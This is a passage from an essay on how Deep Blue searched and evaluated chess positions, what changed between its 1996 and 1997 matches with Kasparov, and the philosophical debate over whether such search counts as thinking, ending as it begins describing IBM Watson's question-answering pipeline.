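A search that stops at a fixed depth can misjudge a position in the middle of an exchange. If it stops just after White's queen captures Black's, the formula puts White a queen ahead, although Black is about to recapture. Programs deal with this by following captures beyond the set depth until the position settles, a step called *quiescence search*. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) cites an early measurement in which a program with quiescence search matched one that searched four half-moves deeper without it.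 Deep Blue also followed checks and escapes from check this way under certain conditions.

### How pruning shrinks the tree

With *alpha-beta pruning*, a program can skip most of the tree and still reach the same answer. In Shannon's example, suppose the program has worked out that White's first move guarantees +1, and the first reply it examines to the second move scores −7. It can drop the second move without examining the other two replies, because Black already has a reply that makes that move worse for White than the first. If the program happens to examine the best moves and replies first, it scores five positions instead of nine.

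The saving grows very quickly with depth. Suppose each side always has 35 legal moves and the program looks 12 half-moves ahead. Full enumeration would then mean scoring 35¹², or about 3.4 × 10¹⁸, end positions. At 200 million positions a second, Deep Blue's usual speed in 1997, this would take more than 500 years.

With ideal move ordering, alpha-beta needs 2 × 35⁶ − 1 end positions, or about 3.7 × 10⁹, which would take about 18 seconds. To prove that White can get at least a certain score, the program can consider only White's best move at each of White's six turns and all 35 replies at each of Black's, which makes 35⁶ positions. To prove that White can get no more, it considers only Black's best replies and all of White's moves, which makes another 35⁶. The two sets share one position, reached when both sides play their best moves.

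How much alpha-beta saves depends on how early the program examines the best moves, which it cannot identify in advance. If it always examined the worst moves first, it would search as large a tree as plain minimax. Deep Blue's chips therefore generated captures in order, starting with the most valuable piece they could take and the least valuable piece that could take it.

The example leaves out several other things. The number of legal moves varies, and a player in check may have only one or two. The count includes only the end positions, not those on the way to them. Different orders of the same moves often lead to the same position, so a program can save work by storing its results. Quiescence search adds work, usually multiplying the number of positions by two to four, and Deep Blue also searched some lines far beyond 12 half-moves. Hsu puts the real total at close to 40 billion positions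 a move, about eleven times the ideal count. At 200 million a second, that takes a little over three minutes.

### Searching everything and searching selectively

Shannon distinguished *type A* programs, which examine every continuation to a fixed depth, from *type B* programs, which follow forcing lines further and try to leave out pointless ones from the start. Chess Programming Wiki's *Type A Strategy* recounts that he expected type A to be slow and weak. He preferred type B, which is closer to how people play.

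Most early programmers agreed with Shannon. But a type B program has to decide which moves are pointless before examining them, so it may throw out a winning tactic that looks absurd at first. According to Chess Programming Wiki's *Claude Shannon*, type B programs were more popular until the 1970s, when faster processors and better algorithms made type A programs stronger. Alpha-beta was essential to this change because it discards a move only after finding a reply that refutes it.

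Deep Blue was mainly a type A machine with type B additions. In the 1997 match its regular search reached about 12 half-moves, and *search extensions* took it to about 40 along lines that its software classed as forcing, such as a series of checks. Even the regular search did not cover every move, because the new chips could drop those they classed as irrelevant in the last few half-moves before quiescence search.

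Deep Blue divided its search between ordinary processors and special chess chips. Its IBM RS/6000 SP supercomputer had 30 processors, each controlling 16 chips, for a total of 480 chips. In a typical search of 12 half-moves, one processor searched the first four, all 30 searched the next four, and the chips searched the last four and ran the quiescence search. Hsu writes that the number of positions grew about a thousandfold with each group of four half-moves. With 35 legal moves per position and no pruning, it would have grown by a factor of about 1.5 million.

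The software on the processors handled less than one percent of the positions but controlled about two-thirds of the search depth. It could therefore spend time choosing which lines to search more deeply without slowing the whole machine. The chips handled the remaining positions, each searching 2 to 2.5 million a second.

### The chess knowledge in the machine

Hsu estimates that a general-purpose computer would have needed up to 40,000 instructions to do what one of Deep Blue's chips did for a single position. Much of that work was evaluation. Deep Blue's evaluation function in 1997 had over 8,000 features, compared with a handful of terms in Shannon's illustrative formula.

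Each chip evaluated positions in two stages. A fast stage added up the values of the pieces and of the squares they stood on. A slower stage, which took 11 times as long, scored features such as pins, trapped pieces, pawn structure and king safety. If a king had not yet castled, for example, the chip scored how safe it would be after castling kingside, after castling queenside and if it stayed in the centre. It then combined the three scores according to how safe each place was and how easily the king could castle.

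At realistic depths, only about 15 percent of positions needed the slow stage of evaluation. A search that tries every move includes many terrible ones, and Hsu reports that in a 12-half-move search, typically 60 to 90 percent of positions are off balance by more than a pawn. The chip could usually reject these on a rough estimate, so Deep Blue dismissed many of its 200 million positions a second almost immediately.

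Like other chess programs, Deep Blue had an *opening book*, a store of positions from the start of the game with replies prepared in advance, so in some positions it did not need to search. The book may have decided the sixth game of the rematch, in which Deep Blue began its winning attack by giving up a knight for a pawn on its eighth move. Kasparov had allowed this because he thought a computer would make the sacrifice only if it had found a concrete gain, and he expected it to retreat instead. In remarks quoted in Chess Programming Wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997*, he says that it captured immediately, so he concluded that somebody had already put the move in.

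Deep Blue also used *endgame tables*, which give the true result of every position with certain pieces left. Programmers build them by working backwards from final positions. The chips themselves held small tables, including one for a king and pawn against a lone king. When the search reached a position in one of these tables, it could use the exact result instead of an estimate.

### What changed between the matches

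The version of Deep Blue that lost the 1996 match owed its strength largely to speed. In *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*, an interview Horgan conducted three weeks after the match, the programmer Joseph Hoane said that techniques meant to mimic human judgement had "failed miserably". His colleague Murray Campbell said nobody in the 1950s would have guessed that playing close to the champion's level would require examining 100 million positions a second. The team spent 15 months after the match improving the machine.

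The New York Times article *What Deep Blue Learned From Grandmasters* (1997) describes a list of improvements that the project manager, Chung-Jen Tan, had by then begun. The team redesigned the chess chip, increased the number of evaluation features from about 6,400, and doubled the machine's speed. They also tried to adapt a program that finds similarities between genetic patterns, to help Deep Blue recognise positions resembling those in grandmasters' games. This failed because moving one piece one square can completely change a position.

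Joel Benjamin, the grandmaster IBM hired, played many positions against the machine and filled notebooks with its mistakes. He noticed that when Deep Blue could exchange pawns to open a file (a column of squares) for its rook, it always did so too early. The evaluation function rewarded a rook on an open file, so the machine opened one as soon as it could. The fix was to reward the rook's placement on the file even before the file was open. Hoane turned such observations into code. In the last two months, three more grandmasters worked on the openings.

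The engineers also made the feature weights adjustable in software, and they changed some between games during the match. Hsu explains that Kasparov had found Deep Blue's weaknesses in 1996 and won the last two games easily, so the team needed to be able to fix such weaknesses quickly. With more software work they could have made the machine two to four times faster, but they chose to spend the time on chess knowledge.

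Kasparov's adviser Friedel came to a similar view. "It's not the 200 million positions per second," he said. "It's the programming." He had run the positions from the rematch through Fritz, a commercial program with a sophisticated evaluation function but about a thousandth of Deep Blue's power. Fritz found 80 percent of Deep Blue's moves within a minute or so, and most of the rest after six or eight hours. It never found about one percent of the moves, even with hints.

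Friedel's test supports this less firmly than he thought. Deep Blue made 260 moves in the match, so one percent is only two or three moves. If Fritz was a thousand times slower, it would have needed about 50 hours to match three minutes of Deep Blue's searching. The moves Fritz missed may have depended on special knowledge, or Fritz may have needed more time.

Hsu offers better evidence. Early in 1997 a hardware fault slowed a single chip to roughly the speed of the fastest commercial program on a personal computer. The team played it against two leading commercial programs, and it won all ten games. Since the speeds were about equal, something other than speed must have made the difference. Ten games is a small sample, and Hsu was testing his own design. He also warned that the result had no bearing on the chip's real playing strength, because the chip repeatedly exploited serious weaknesses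 in the commercial programs.

Deep Blue's speed doubled between the 1996 and 1997 matches, but this added little search depth. If the number of positions grows a thousandfold every four half-moves, as Hsu says, each further half-move takes between five and six times as long, so a machine twice as fast would look only about 0.4 of a half-move further ahead. Deep Blue could hardly have reached its level without great speed, but most of its improvement between the matches probably came from the added knowledge and the redesigned chip. The team agreed that better evaluation was the main improvement, though the extra speed helped. To measure each contribution properly, someone would have had to test the 1997 evaluation function at the 1996 speed, and the 1996 function at the 1997 speed, in many games against strong opponents.

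### The move that came from a bug

One story about the rematch suggests that a move some people took for deep insight was an accident. On move 44 of the first game, which it was losing, Deep Blue put a rook at the far end of the board. The rook achieved nothing there, and the machine's team resigned after Kasparov's reply.

In *Kasparov vs. DEEP BLUE*, a 2014 NPR radio segment, Campbell said that Deep Blue had been calculating a move that would make the game last as long as possible, but switched at the last second to a very bad one because a bug made it play at random. He had heard that Kasparov's team stayed up that night looking for the logic in the move.

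The statistician Nate Silver had already told the story in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012). Boyd (2015) reports that Silver argued the move shook Kasparov's confidence because he took it for "a sign of superior intelligence". Campbell's own theory was that Kasparov missed the draw at the end of the second game because he overestimated the machine and assumed it would never have allowed one.

The bug is well supported. Campbell helped build the machine and was at the match, he was admitting a fault in his own work, and the surviving record of the game fits his account. The evidence for the claim about Kasparov's state of mind is much weaker. Campbell called it a theory and said he did not know whether it was true. Kasparov's aide Mig Greengard told NPR that Kasparov dismissed it as ridiculous and said the move had no effect on him. Kasparov might not have wanted to admit that a random move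 had fooled him, but his denial is the only direct testimony about what he thought. *The Man vs. The Machine documentary* (Friedel, 2014) discusses a film that repeats Silver's claim. Friedel had advised Kasparov in 1997 and was well placed to confirm the claim, but he left his readers to judge it.

Greengard placed the shock in the second game, when Deep Blue refused a bait that Kasparov expected any computer to take. The grandmaster John Nunn, whose 1997 notes Friedel reprints, points out that on its 36th move Deep Blue could have used its queen to win two pawns. Most programs would have done so, although it would have given Kasparov chances to attack. Deep Blue exchanged pawns instead and, on its next move, placed a bishop where it blocked those chances. Nunn wondered whether very deep analysis or some subtle programming explained the choice, and nobody has offered evidence that it came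 from a bug.

Later retellings mix up these events. TIME links the glitch to the move that made Kasparov suspect cheating, but that move came in the second game. Distillations' *Thinking Machines*, a popular history of AI, describes the first-game move as a sacrifice for a short-term advantage, but the rook went to a square where no white piece could capture it.

Kasparov was puzzled that Deep Blue could find a subtle plan in the second game yet overlook his chance to draw, but the draw may simply have been too many moves away for it to find. Nunn marks Deep Blue's 44th move, a king move, as the error that let Kasparov escape. Counting from this error, Kasparov's drawing line runs for 14 half-moves and includes several quiet moves that make no immediate threat. Deep Blue's regular search reached about 12 half-moves, and its extensions followed forcing moves.

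If Kasparov's team did look for a plan in the random move, they made the same kind of mistake as ELIZA's users. The builders could not easily have explained a genuine move either. Campbell told Horgan in 1996 that it was hard to say why the machine had chosen a move after examining some 20 billion, and the program printed only its main line. Hsu added that the machine could choose different moves in the same position on different runs, because its processors worked in parallel. But the bug explains only one move out of 260, in a position that Deep Blue was already losing, and does not make its play in the second game any less impressive.

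### How well "brute force" fits

"Brute force" is an accurate description of Deep Blue's regular search, which examined nearly every legal move for both sides to a depth of about 12 half-moves, including moves that no competent player would consider. This approach succeeded where early attempts to select only plausible moves had failed. Unlike Deep Blue, Kasparov did not examine billions of positions before each move.

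Distillations explains brute force through the example of a computer guessing a four-digit cash-card code by trying 0000, 0001, 0002 and so on. The comparison fails because the code-guessing program needs no judgement, since the cash machine confirms the right code. Deep Blue's search almost never reached the end of a game. If it had scored only wins, draws and losses, nearly every position after 12 half-moves would have received the same score, leaving no basis for choosing between moves. Without an evaluation function, Deep Blue would have played terrible chess even while searching 200 million positions a second.

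The term "brute force" also leaves out two ways Deep Blue selected what to search. It ordered moves, which made alpha-beta pruning effective, and it extended some lines to more than three times the depth of the rest. It still selected far less than a person does. The number of positions searched does not settle whether such a search counts as thinking.

People supplied nearly all of Deep Blue's chess knowledge, whereas AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, learned to evaluate positions by playing against itself. This helps reconcile two seemingly conflicting remarks by Tan. In 1996 he told Horgan that the project was "not AI", because it had reduced chess to computation. After the rematch he told the New York Times that "we programmed it to play like a grandmaster". Before the match began, Benjamin and the engineers had turned some of a grandmaster's judgement into numbers, which Deep Blue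 applied to far more positions than any grandmaster could consider.

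## The argument that blind search is not thought

Tan's remark that the Deep Blue project was "not AI" matched IBM's public position. In the frequently asked questions on its website for the matches, IBM said that Deep Blue did not use artificial intelligence. Larry Taylor, the AI researcher who called this ridiculous, quoted most of IBM's answer in his message of 12 May 1997 to the humanities discussion group. IBM explained that earlier machines had tried to mimic human thinking and had played badly, that no formula exists for intuition, and that Deep Blue's designers had relied more on computing power. It wrote that the machine "doesn't think, it reacts", and called it stunningly effective at chess problems but less intelligent than the stupidest person.

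IBM denied both that Deep Blue used AI and that it thought. These are separate claims, because a program can come out of AI research without thinking, as ELIZA did.

### Korf's reply to IBM

Richard Korf, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, disputed IBM's claim in *Does Deep-Blue use AI?*, a paper for a 1997 workshop of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). He called the claim inaccurate, typical of the field and harmful to it. He wrote his main argument before anyone knew the result of the rematch, so he was not simply claiming a victory for his profession after the event.

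Korf granted that IBM's answer was correct if "artificial intelligence" meant the simulation of human thought, as IBM seemed to assume, because no person evaluates 200 million positions a second. But AI researchers also use many techniques that nobody would propose as theories of human psychology. Deep Blue's main method, alpha-beta search with an evaluation function, was one of the field's earliest products. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had published the minimax rule in their 1944 book on game theory, and AI researchers in the 1950s added pruning and the scoring of unfinished positions. Korf thought this method deserved the name AI at least as much as any other technique.

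Korf called the denial typical because successful branches of AI tend to leave the field, as McCorduck had also noticed. He added that this harms AI, because the public and other computer scientists then judge it by its failures and its untested new branches.

Korf's best example came from IBM's website, which gave some credit for Deep Blue to *expert systems*, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, and cited the opening book as evidence. Korf replied that the book was a rote table of moves containing no rules, and that the program stopped using it after the first few moves. He supposed that IBM mentioned expert systems because the public found the term more palatable than "artificial intelligence" and more familiar than "heuristic search".

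Korf was right about the history, and his argument refutes the claim that Deep Blue had nothing to do with AI. But it has no bearing on IBM's other claim, that the machine did not think.

### What IBM might have gained

Several writers guessed at IBM's motives. Korf thought the term "AI" had become tainted, partly because researchers had promised a computer champion within ten years almost continuously since about 1960. He wrote that IBM treated the matches as marketing and would naturally avoid a label with bad associations. *Into the Deep Blue Yonder*, by the philosopher Tim van Gelder (1997), suggested instead that IBM feared people would take the machine too seriously. In van Gelder's account, IBM would be responsible if a computer had humiliated mankind, and it did not want the public to think of HAL or Dr Frankenstein.

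A third possible motive is that IBM had computers to sell. In a two-part commentary, *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997), Simon and the computer scientist Toshinori Munakata observed that IBM avoided speaking of AI and concentrated on its large parallel processor. The company's promotional literature named the RS/6000 SP, which customers could buy for problems such as scheduling, as the power behind Deep Blue.

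All of this is conjecture. None of these writers cites an internal IBM document or anyone who worked on the website. IBM may simply have published what its engineers believed. Hoane and Tan had said much the same to Horgan in 1996, when Deep Blue had just lost a match and IBM had no victory to play down. Even if IBM had a commercial reason to deny that its machine thought, the denial could still be true.

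### The argument step by step

Van Gelder rejected the view that Deep Blue was a mindless calculator, but he set out the reasoning behind it more fully than IBM did. On this view, Kasparov thinks about his options, while Deep Blue follows fixed rules for a vast number of simple calculations, none of which requires the least understanding. Kasparov needs only a few hundred lines of play at most because his intelligence tells him where to look. Deep Blue lacks this ability and has to look everywhere. As an argument, it runs:

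1. Deep Blue reached its moves by steps that involve no understanding.
2. Behaviour is intelligent only if the process that produces it involves understanding.
3. So Deep Blue's chess was not intelligent.

No single step in Deep Blue's search involved understanding, since a chip can add up the values of pieces or compare two scores without any grasp of chess. But this does not show that the whole process involved no understanding. An orchestra can play a symphony even though no single violinist can. Anyone who uses the argument therefore has to give some reason for thinking that the whole process lacked understanding too.

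### Searle's two rooms

John Searle, who called Deep Blue a hunk of junk in 1996, had published his reason in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), a reply to researchers who claimed that their programs literally understood English sentences. He imagined himself, knowing no Chinese, in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a book of instructions in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, though he does not know they are questions. He follows the instructions and passes out symbols that are good answers. The people outside believe that someone in the room understands Chinese, but Searle does not understand a word.

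The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out Searle's argument. If running the right program were enough for understanding Chinese, anything that ran the program would understand Chinese. Searle could run it without understanding Chinese, so running the program is not enough. The rules can refer to the symbols' shapes (their *syntax*), but they don't supply the symbols' meaning (their *semantics*). Alan Turing had described a similar arrangement for chess in 1948. His "paper machine" was a chess program in plain English that a person could carry out by hand without knowing the game, but he drew no pessimistic conclusion from it.

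Searle applied his argument to Deep Blue in "I Married a Computer", a 1999 essay in The New York Review of Books about a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. This time the man in the room does not know how to play chess. He receives symbols that represent positions, looks up what to do in a rule book, and passes back symbols that represent moves. If the rule book is good enough, he wins, and people outside call him a good chess player. Searle said they would be totally mistaken. He thought Deep Blue was in the same situation, because its symbols could just as well have stood for baseball plays or dance steps. He concluded that Kasparov's real opponents were the engineers and programmers.

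Kurzweil replied in a letter to The New York Review of Books that the man is only the central processing unit, a small part of the system, and that the understanding is spread over the whole program and the billions of notes the man would have to make. "I understand English, but none of my neurons do," he wrote. He also objected that the man would need millions of years to follow such a program, which is about right for Deep Blue. By Hsu's figures, it searched close to 40 billion positions a move, and each would take up to 40,000 ordinary computer instructions. A man who carried out one instruction a second could therefore need some 50 million years to make a single move.

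Searle replied that the time does not matter, because the point is what symbol manipulation can achieve in principle. He argued that the man fails to understand because he cannot get from the symbols to what they mean, and neither can the whole computer. Searle had also long argued against people who said that the system understands. If the man memorised the rules, did all the calculations in his head and left the room, he would be the entire system, but he still would not know the Chinese word for hamburger.

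The philosopher John Haugeland thought this missed the point, since the man would still only be carrying out the operations of another mind, which might understand what he did not. Similarly, one computer can simulate another that works quite differently, and facts about the first need not hold for the second. Searle's critics show only that the man's ignorance does not rule out a second mind that understands Chinese, not that such a mind exists. Most readers find it hard to believe in one, but they are also picturing a man with a book rather than 50 million years of unbroken work.

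The chess room is also a weaker argument than the Chinese room because chess refers to very little outside itself. The Chinese word for hamburger refers to something outside the room, which the man has never connected with the symbol. In chess, Van Gelder points out, nothing beyond the board is relevant to the game. A bottle cap can serve as a knight if the players move it like one. A man who had mastered the rule book and could work out which replies expose a king would know most of what there is to know about the pieces. He would not know that he was playing a game or why anyone enjoys winning, and neither did Deep Blue. People need that knowledge to understand the place of chess in human life, but they can choose a good move without it.

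Searle also distinguished two senses of "intelligence". In the psychological sense, a being is intelligent because of its mental processes, so a machine with no mental life has no intelligence. In the other sense, which he called metaphorical, people call a machine intelligent because it gives them better results, and he accepted that a chess computer is more intelligent than Kasparov in that sense. He was even willing to assume that computers would do everything Kurzweil predicted, but he disputed Kurzweil's claims about consciousness and understanding. If Searle is right, Deep Blue had no mind, but his argument does not limit how well it or any later machine could perform.

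### McDermott on parts that are not intelligent

Drew McDermott's *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997) disputed the inference that Deep Blue lacked intelligence because it calculated blindly. A shorter version appeared in the New York Times on 14 May 1997, three days after the match. McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale University, admitted that he had wrongly told students in his introductory course the year before that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players.

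Saying that the brain contains an intelligent part does not explain intelligence, because that part's intelligence then needs explaining. An explanation has to reach parts that are not intelligent and show how they produce intelligence together. A neuron carries out hundreds of tiny operations a second, and none of them shows intelligence. McDermott wrote that if scientists ever build a truly intelligent computer, its computations will look as blind as Deep Blue's. If blind steps proved that a system does not think, they would also prove that Kasparov does not think, since his neurons' operations are blind too.

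McDermott's argument does not refute Searle, who agreed that the brain is a biological machine but believed that its particular biology causes consciousness and that computation alone cannot. On Searle's view, Deep Blue lacks understanding because it is a computer, not because its individual steps are simple. Most of those who called Deep Blue blind in 1997 were making the cruder complaint about simple steps, which McDermott decisively answers.

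When people told McDermott that grandmasters such as Kasparov do not examine 200 million move sequences a second, he asked, "How do you know?" They usually answered that grandmasters are not aware of doing so. But people are unaware of nearly everything that happens in their brains. McDermott compared chess to recognising speech, which computers in the 1990s did with hidden Markov models, a statistical method for working out which words most probably produced a series of sounds. Someone who objected that he simply hears a word and finds it familiar would not have explained how his brain recognises it.

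McDermott gave an example of what might lie behind a grandmaster's insight. Perhaps most of the skill comes from comparing the position on the board with 10,000 positions the player has studied. The right one "just occurs" to the player, and people call this insight because the player does not notice the comparisons. If a computer did the same thing, everyone could see it checking the positions one by one, and the trick would look dull. McDermott tended to agree that grandmasters do not search as Deep Blue does, but he denied that their method, whatever it is, would look any less mechanical once somebody wrote it down.

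He then argued that if the unconscious method gives intelligent results, and a computer's explicit method gives essentially the same results, the computer's method is intelligent too. This does not follow from his point about parts. It assumes that equal results are enough for equal intelligence, which Ned Block had disputed sixteen years earlier.

### Why narrowness is a different objection

McDermott nevertheless began his essay by agreeing that Deep Blue was not actually intelligent, and his reason was that it was too narrow. He took the essence of intelligence to be the ability to react creatively to a wide variety of situations, and Deep Blue could win a game of chess but could not recognise a chess piece, pick one up or talk about the game. By the end of the essay he called the machine "a 'little bit' intelligent", since it knew a great deal about a tiny area. The two views are consistent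 if intelligence comes in degrees and Deep Blue had too little of it to be called intelligent without qualification.

An observer can test whether a machine is narrow by giving it other tasks, without knowing anything about its circuits. Van Gelder traces this kind of test to René Descartes, who proposed in the seventeenth century to tell people from automata by conversation and by the range of their skills. The complaint about blind steps does not depend on what a machine can do. It applies to every computer that anyone could build, since all of them work by simple steps. By the standard set out earlier for moved goalposts, a later machine could meet McDermott's criterion, but none could meet the blind-search criterion.

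The complaint that Deep Blue could only play chess is easy to confuse with the complaint that it did not think. Van Gelder describes critics who reasoned that Deep Blue could do nothing but play chess because it played without really thinking. But a pocket calculator does one job because its makers built it for one job, and the same is true of Deep Blue. Its chips generated chess moves and scored chess positions, so they could not have played checkers even if they had been thinking.

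### Dennett and Simon on how different Kasparov was

Another objection is that Kasparov and Deep Blue did much the same thing. In *Higher Games*, an essay for MIT Technology Review ten years after the match, the philosopher Daniel Dennett denied that Deep Blue's methods were entirely unlike the exploration Kasparov used to find his moves. He wrote that, so far as anyone knows, Kasparov's brain is itself a massively parallel search engine, with outstanding techniques for not wasting time on unlikely branches. Bioethics Today's *Gary Kasparov and other protein machines* quotes Dennett's challenge to people who said that machines do not really play chess: "Well, then, what would be *really* playing chess?"

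The blog post *daniel dennett exceeds his competence* (2007) quotes Dennett's claim that since nobody knows how Kasparov's brain plays chess, there is no evidence yet that his means are so very unlike Deep Blue's. The blogger replied that people can know two methods differ without knowing exactly how one of them works. For example, if someone adds a pawn that makes no difference to a position, a human player sees that the position is essentially the same, while the computer starts its whole analysis again.

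The blogger is right about this. A psychologist could time players on both positions, so the example does not depend on introspection. McDermott's caution was better judged than Dennett's claim because it allowed for the evidence that the methods differ. But Dennett's question still needs an answer. Someone who thinks that real chess requires Kasparov's method has to say which feature of the method, other than its use by people, makes it real.

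Simon and Munakata argued that Deep Blue had three kinds of chess knowledge that human players also have. It had a large store of openings, it could put approximate values on positions, and it could notice patterns that distinguish one kind of position from another and weigh features accordingly. A bishop, for example, might count for more with one arrangement of pawns than with another. People use such knowledge to choose a good move after very little search, which Simon and Munakata estimated was almost certainly never more than 1,000 branches. By Hsu's figure, Deep Blue looked at 40 billion positions, some 40 million times as many.

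Simon and Munakata inferred much of this from how Deep Blue played and what its builders had told the public, and they wrote that it "appears" or "seems" to have these abilities. Hsu's later account of how the chips scored king safety supports what they said about evaluation. They also acknowledged that Deep Blue was still far behind people in recognising patterns and using them for intuition and creativity. They said its designers had meant to combine speed with knowledge, not to imitate a person.

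In the other half of the same commentary, the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan attributed the victory to "brute calculating ability" and called computers really quite dumb. Judging the same six games, Seirawan measured the machine against everything a brain can do, including poetry and humour, whereas Simon asked what it needed to know to play as it did. Simon had the better case on that narrower question, because a process that assesses whether a king is safe and favours moves that keep it safe has at least part of what people mean by understanding king safety.

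### McCarthy's complaint

John McCarthy had no philosophical objection to thinking machines, but computer chess disappointed him. In *AI as Sport* (McCarthy, 1997), a book review for the journal Science, he recalled that the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod had in 1965 called chess the *Drosophila* of AI. *Drosophila* is the fruit fly that geneticists study because it is cheap to keep and breeds fast. McCarthy wrote that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding fruit flies for racing, which would have produced some science but mainly very fast fruit flies.

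McCarthy listed three things that human players do and that programs would also need to do on problems harder than chess. One is discarding most moves without examining them, which early programs also did until programmers gave up the practice around 1969. Another is reasoning by analogy. An early Soviet program could detect that a move had failed in a similar position and ignore it unless something relevant had changed. McCarthy complained that by 1997 programs spent most of their time rejecting the same moves millions of times.

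People divide a position into parts, such as the king's side and the queen's side, think about each separately and then consider how the parts affect each other. McCarthy suggested imagining chess on a board 8 squares by 32. People would play almost as well as on the ordinary board, but programs of the time would face so many moves at each turn that they could not search deeply. He thought this also explained why computers were so weak at go, where a player may have up to 361 possible moves.

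McCarthy's description of the programmers as substituting computer power for thought resembles IBM's redescription, but his point differed from that of the people who called the search blind. He thought a program that discarded moves, drew analogies and divided up the board would have done more of what thinking requires, even though each of its steps would have been as mechanical as Deep Blue's. He complained that researchers had learned too little from the victory about the methods that harder problems need. He proposed tournaments with severe limits on computation, perhaps one second a move on identical machines, so that a program could win only through better ideas.

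Korf, by contrast, had wanted the field to celebrate a win as a glorious success. He and McCarthy were answering different questions, since a program can be a fine product of AI even if its makers learn little from it. McCarthy's criticism of Deep Blue as science is fair, except for one point that he corrected himself in a footnote. He had heard that Deep Blue did discard some moves deep in the tree without examining them, and Hsu's description of the chips confirms it.

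### Block's machine and where Deep Blue stands

The hardest test of McDermott's claim that equal results mean equal intelligence is a machine the philosopher Ned Block imagined in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block wanted to know whether sensible behaviour is enough for intelligence, however a system produces it. The number of conversations two people could type in an hour is enormous but finite, so a large team of clever programmers could in principle write down every one in which the second party always replies sensibly. The machine stores this list. When someone types a sentence, it finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one and prints the next line. After each later sentence, it does the same with the conversations that match the whole exchange so far.

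Block's machine would hold a sensible conversation about anything, yet he judged that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun for that exact conversation, so all the intelligence in its replies is the programmers'.

He supported this with a story about a chess player called Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once, taking Black against one and White against the other, and passes each grandmaster's moves to the other. The grandmasters are really playing each other, and Jones is certain to score one point out of two without knowing any chess. Nobody who learned his method would still call him a genius. Kasparov suspected that people had made some of Deep Blue's moves, and if they had, the machine would have deserved no more credit than Jones.

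An obvious objection is that nobody could build Block's machine. Block estimated that an hour's conversation might need 10¹⁵⁰⁰ stored strings, more than there are particles in the universe. He replied that he was attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*, which a single conceivable counterexample can refute. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, argues that the machine's lack of intelligence shows in its use of language and not in its inner workings. If that is correct, even this example does not show that intelligence depends on mechanism. But the story of Jones is hard to explain away, because he plays grandmaster moves and only his method shows that he lacks a grandmaster's skill.

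Block's argument supports IBM and Searle only on the point that the way a system reaches its answers can count against its intelligence. He also imagined Martians who behave like people but process information quite differently, and he called it crude chauvinism to deny them intelligence for that reason. He disagreed with Searle about computers, because he thought that some systems that only manipulate symbols are intelligent. The machine he imagined is unintelligent because its processing is of the most elementary sort, and he wrote that it would be just as stupid if it had come into existence by accident, with no programmers.

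Deep Blue's opening book and endgame tables did work like Block's machine, since they held answers stored in advance. If the knight sacrifice in the sixth game came from the book, as Kasparov concluded, the credit for that move belongs to whoever put it there. IBM made a similar claim about the whole machine when it said on its website that Kasparov was "playing the ghosts of grandmasters past".

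Outside the opening book and endgame tables, this is wrong. No grandmaster had stored a reply to the position in the second game where Deep Blue declined to win two pawns. The machine chose its move there by comparing continuations that nobody had examined before, and its builders could seldom say why it preferred one move to another. Benjamin and the engineers had supplied general principles, such as how much an open file is worth. Block allowed for this, writing that if people build general problem-solving methods into a machine, the intelligence it then shows is its own, just as a child's intelligence is not that of its parents.

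It is harder to say whether Deep Blue's processing was rich enough. Block suggested that richness might involve learning and abstract principles of problem-solving, but admitted he could not say much more. Deep Blue did not learn during a game, and it repeated one fairly simple procedure billions of times. Dennett had proposed to Block that an intelligent system must also avert the *exponential explosion* of search, in which each extra step multiplies the work. Alpha-beta pruning only postpones the explosion, because every further half-move still made Deep Blue's search five or six times as long. But Block warned that human thinking may only postpone it too, in which case a rule requiring more than postponement would count people as unintelligent.

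On this evidence, Deep Blue belongs in a different category from the lookup table, though not a very distant one. "It doesn't think" is a fair description of how it chose the moves it took from storage. To say the same of the moves it searched for, IBM would have needed to explain what thinking requires beyond using relevant knowledge to compare possible futures. Its only explanation was that people do it differently.

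## Watson and the charge of statistical lookup

Deep Blue looked up only its prepared openings and some endings. Watson took nearly all its facts from text people had written, so critics had more reason than they had with Deep Blue to say that it only looked up its answers. Some added that it matched words statistically and knew nothing about their meaning. IBM's engineers published a detailed account of Watson before the match, and readers can use it to check both claims.

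### From a clue to a list of candidates

Watson ran on DeepQA, IBM's question-answering software. Ferrucci and colleagues count more than 100 techniques in it for analysing language, finding possible answers and scoring evidence. They thought how these worked together mattered far more than any one of them.

Before the match, the team gave Watson encyclopedias, dictionaries, newswire articles, literary works and other texts. A program then searched the web for related documents and added their most informative passages. During play, Watson was not connected to the web. It could not hear the host and received its clues as text. In PBS's *Smartest Machine* (2011), a set of answers to viewers' questions, Ferrucci explained that the team had left out speech recognition because hearing errors would have made it harder to judge how well the machine answered questions.

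The software first worked out what answer a clue required by parsing the grammar and looking for the *focus*, the words that the answer would replace. In "When hit by electrons, a phosphor gives off electromagnetic energy in this form", the focus is "this form", and replacing it with "light" gives a true statement. The software also looked for relations between things, such as one state bordering another to the north.

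Some clues had to be broken into parts. The answer to one was the northernmost of the four countries with which the United States had no diplomatic relations. DeepQA could first identify the four as Bhutan, Cuba, Iran and North Korea, and then determine which lay farthest north.

Watson then ran several searches at once over documents, short passages and databases, and turned the results into several hundred candidate answers. If an encyclopedia article matched the clue, for example, its title became a candidate. The team accepted many wrong candidates at this stage because later steps could reject a wrong answer but could not recover a missing one. The right answer was among the top 250 candidates for about 85 percent of clues. A quick filter then cut the list to about 100.

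### Weighing the evidence

For each remaining candidate, the software searched again, this time for passages that contained the candidate along with words from the clue. More than 50 scoring programs then rated the evidence, each using a different method.

One clue required the name of the person who received a presidential pardon on 8 September 1974, and one of the passages the software found was "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974". A scorer that counts shared words, with extra credit for rare ones, rates Ford and Nixon almost equally on this passage, as does one that finds the longest similar stretch of text. A third scorer compares the grammatical structure of the clue with that of the passage and rates Nixon higher, because he is the one who received the pardon.

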